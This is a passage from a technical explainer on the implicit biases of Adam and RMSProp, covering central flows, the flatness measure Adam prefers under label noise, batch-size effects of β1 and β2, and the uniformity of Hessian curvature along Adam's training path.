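At first, the flows with a stronger push reduced the loss more slowly, but over a longer period the order reversed. The flow without the push passed through sharper regions, where 2/S is small, and fell behind the other two. The flow with the larger learning rate took the largest steps and reduced the loss fastest.

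An experiment with RMSProp, using a ResNet on part of CIFAR-10, removed the push towards lower curvature by setting the derivative of the Hessian to zero wherever it appeared in the flow. Without that push, the flow moved into increasingly sharp regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly than ordinary RMSProp.

The mechanism is harder to derive for RMSProp, because its step sizes also depend on the gradient. With a large η and a small β2, however, the flow simplifies to

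dw/dt = −P̂⁻¹·(∇L + (η²/4)·∇tr(P̂))

Here P̂ is the preconditioner found by minimising tr(P) alone. The extra term moves the weights to places where this trace is smaller, which lets RMSProp take longer steps. As in Scalar RMSProp, η affects only the strength of this term.

These ablations are good evidence because they change only one term and keep the rule for the step size. But they are only possible on the simulated flow, because a real optimiser can't oscillate without also being pushed towards lower curvature. They also cover only full-batch training of small networks without momentum. Flow models now exist for more optimisers, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) compares them for Adam and AdamW, so a similar test with momentum should be possible.

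The mechanism would also explain why gradient descent trained slowly when researchers reset its step size to 1/S at every step. At that step size no direction is unstable, so no oscillation holds the sharpness down, and the steps shrink as the sharpness rises.

### The kind of flatness Adam prefers under label noise

Noise also perturbs the weights, so it can push them towards flatter regions even when the optimiser is stable. Li, Wen and Lyu (*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, 2025) worked out which kind of flatness this favours. They consider a network that can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, so that its minima form a smooth surface. They add a fresh random error to the label at every training step, which makes the covariance of the gradient noise αH close to the minima, for some constant α.

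For each parameter j, ν therefore settles at αH_jj, where H_jj is the parameter's own curvature, and the effective step size is proportional to 1/√H_jj. With small steps, the variance of the jitter is proportional to the step size. Weighting the gradient of each curvature by this variance gives a push proportional to

Σ ∇H_jj/√H_jj = 2·∇(Σ √H_jj)

Adam and RMSProp therefore drift along the surface towards a lower sum of the square roots of the curvatures. Stochastic gradient descent uses the same step size for every parameter, so it lowers the sum of the curvatures themselves, which is the trace of the Hessian. Suppose one minimum has curvatures of 4 and 4 and another has 9 and 0. Stochastic gradient descent drifts towards the first, because its curvatures sum to 8 rather than 9. Adam drifts towards the second, because the square roots of its curvatures sum to 3 rather than 4.

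The square root comes from the noise, and RMSProp reduces a different measure of curvature when the weights move because of oscillation at the stability limit. If the parameters don't interact and η is large, full-batch RMSProp swings every parameter by the same η/2. The variances are then equal, so the push lowers the plain sum of the curvatures.

Li and colleagues prove their result for small η, with β1 at most 0.9 and no weight decay, over a number of steps of order 1/η². They also require 1 − β2 to shrink in proportion to η². At η = 0.001, η² is a millionth, but Adam's default 1 − β2 is a thousandth, so ν changes much faster in practice than in the limit they analyse.

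They tested the prediction on a regression problem with 10,000 coefficients, of which only 50 were nonzero. The model wrote each coefficient as a² − b², with a and b as its weights. When one weight in each pair is zero, the sum of the square roots of the curvatures is proportional to the sum of √|coefficient|, while the trace is proportional to the sum of |coefficient|. Adam's measure therefore favours solutions with fewer nonzero coefficients. Adam's test loss dropped sharply to near zero at about 420 training examples, whereas that of stochastic gradient descent fell more gradually as the data grew. Dividing by ν raised to a small positive power, instead of by √ν, was enough to produce the sudden drop, which suggests that the division by ν causes it.

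The second test used linear networks with two or five layers to recover a low-rank matrix. As predicted, Adam reached a lower sum of square roots than stochastic gradient descent, but it had a higher Hessian trace and a higher test error. Adam can therefore lower one measure of curvature while another stays high, so a claim that an optimiser finds flat minima should specify the measure.

### How batch size changes the effect of β1 and β2

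Adam's two averages also affect which weights it reaches, because they contain gradients from earlier positions. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, replace Adam with an algorithm that uses only the current weights, plus a correction for the missing memory. With full-batch gradients and small ε, the correction for each parameter is the corresponding entry of

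(β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2))·∇‖g‖₁

divided by the size of that parameter's gradient. Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes. The two fractions are the average ages of the gradients in m and ν, which are 9 and 999 steps at the default settings. A positive coefficient would steer Adam towards smaller slopes, but the coefficient here is −990.

The negative sign arises because ν is out of date. Where slopes have been shrinking, ν still includes the older, larger ones, which shortens the step. Where slopes have been growing, ν is too small, so Adam takes longer steps along those parameters.

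Minibatch noise adds terms that can reverse this. Their size depends on the noise scale relative to the batch size. The noise scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. The table shows how raising one constant changes the bias towards smaller slopes.

| Change | Batch much smaller than the noise scale | Batch much larger than the noise scale |
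|---|---|---|
| Raise β2, with β1 = 0.9 | Stronger | Weaker |
| Raise β1, with β2 = 0.999 | Weaker | Stronger |

The predicted reversal occurs at twice the noise scale for β2 and at about the noise scale for β1. Cattaneo and Shigida treat these as predictions of direction only. To derive them, they replaced each parameter's noise-to-signal ratio with a single average, dropped higher-order noise terms and used a heuristic argument to justify dropping another term.

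They trained a small Transformer on WikiText-2 until it overfitted, with β1 = 0.9. At small batch sizes, a larger β2 mostly improved the best validation perplexity, but this trend gradually reversed as the batch size grew. A 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens showed a similar reversal in both ‖g‖₁ and the largest rise in loss that a small change to every weight could cause.

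These quantities are related to flatness but don't measure the Hessian's curvature. Changing every weight by up to a small ρ can raise the loss by about ρ·‖g‖₁, but a steep, straight slope has a large ‖g‖₁ and no curvature. The result shows that β2 and batch size affect where Adam goes, but it is weaker evidence about whether they change the stability limit.

Cattaneo and Shigida's result need not contradict the label-noise result, in which Adam always lowers a measure of curvature, because the two cover different timescales. Cattaneo and Shigida keep β1 and β2 fixed and follow Adam for on the order of 1/η steps, whereas Li and colleagues follow it for on the order of 1/η² steps near the minima. ‖g‖₁ is zero at every exact minimum, so its value there does not distinguish sharp minima from flat ones.

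### Curvature becomes more even along Adam's path

The restart experiment at the beginning doesn't show why Adam's region was easier to train in. Jiang and colleagues suspected that curvature varied less between parameters there. For each layer, they sampled 200 parameters and divided the largest absolute diagonal entry of the Hessian by the median one, so a lower ratio means more even curvature.

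The table gives the ratio for three layers of a Transformer trained to translate German into English, and for the same model trained on random target words. Both optimisers started from the same weights.

| Layer and targets | Start | Gradient descent with momentum, epoch 55 | Adam, epoch 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, real | 83 | 46 | 5.7 |
| 18, real | 15 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 24, real | 37 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
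| 15, random | 32 | 493 | 51 |
| 18, random | 20 | 79 | 3.6 |
| 24, random | 35 | 602 | 3.5 |

Jiang and colleagues found that Adam's ratio was lower in most layers even when they compared points with equal training loss, which suggests that being further ahead in training does not alone explain the difference. When they switched from stochastic gradient descent to Adam partway through a run, the gaps in both the ratio and the loss gradually closed. They also proved that, for a two-layer linear network, the ratio stays close to 1 under Adam but grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the network's width under gradient descent with momentum.

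The pattern did not hold in the first few layers. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, Adam's ratio was no lower, and Adam did not train faster. With strong weight decay, Adam sometimes had the higher ratio but still trained faster, so uniform curvature can't be the whole reason for its speed. The ratio also doesn't measure the overall level of curvature, because doubling every entry of the Hessian leaves it unchanged.

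### What a correlation between step size and curvature can show

If the optimiser also changes the curvature, a match between step size and curvature doesn't show which of them adjusted. For example, training a network with plain gradient descent at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would typically give sharpness values (S) near 200, 100 and 50. A plot of step size against 2/S would show a close match, although the step size stayed fixed during each run.

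Adam's effective sharpness also settled at its threshold when ν was frozen and only the curvature could adjust. In a bowl, the curvature is fixed, so only ν can adjust.

Most training lies between these two cases, and changing the learning rate can show how much of the adjustment comes from ν and how much from the sharpness S. Suppose η doubles in Scalar RMSProp and the effective sharpness, ηS/√ν, later returns to 2. If √ν has grown by a factor of 1.6 and S has fallen by 20%, the two changes together cancel the doubling, with most of the adjustment coming from ν. Timing also helps separate the two effects, because ν can respond within its memory of 1/(1 − β2) steps, while the weights may need much longer to reach a flatter region.

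Comparisons between parameters are also harder to interpret if Adam's path leads to regions where curvatures are similar, because there is less variation for the step sizes to match. A weak correlation between step size and curvature late in training could then mean that the step sizes don't depend on curvature, or that the optimiser has already removed most of the differences in curvature.
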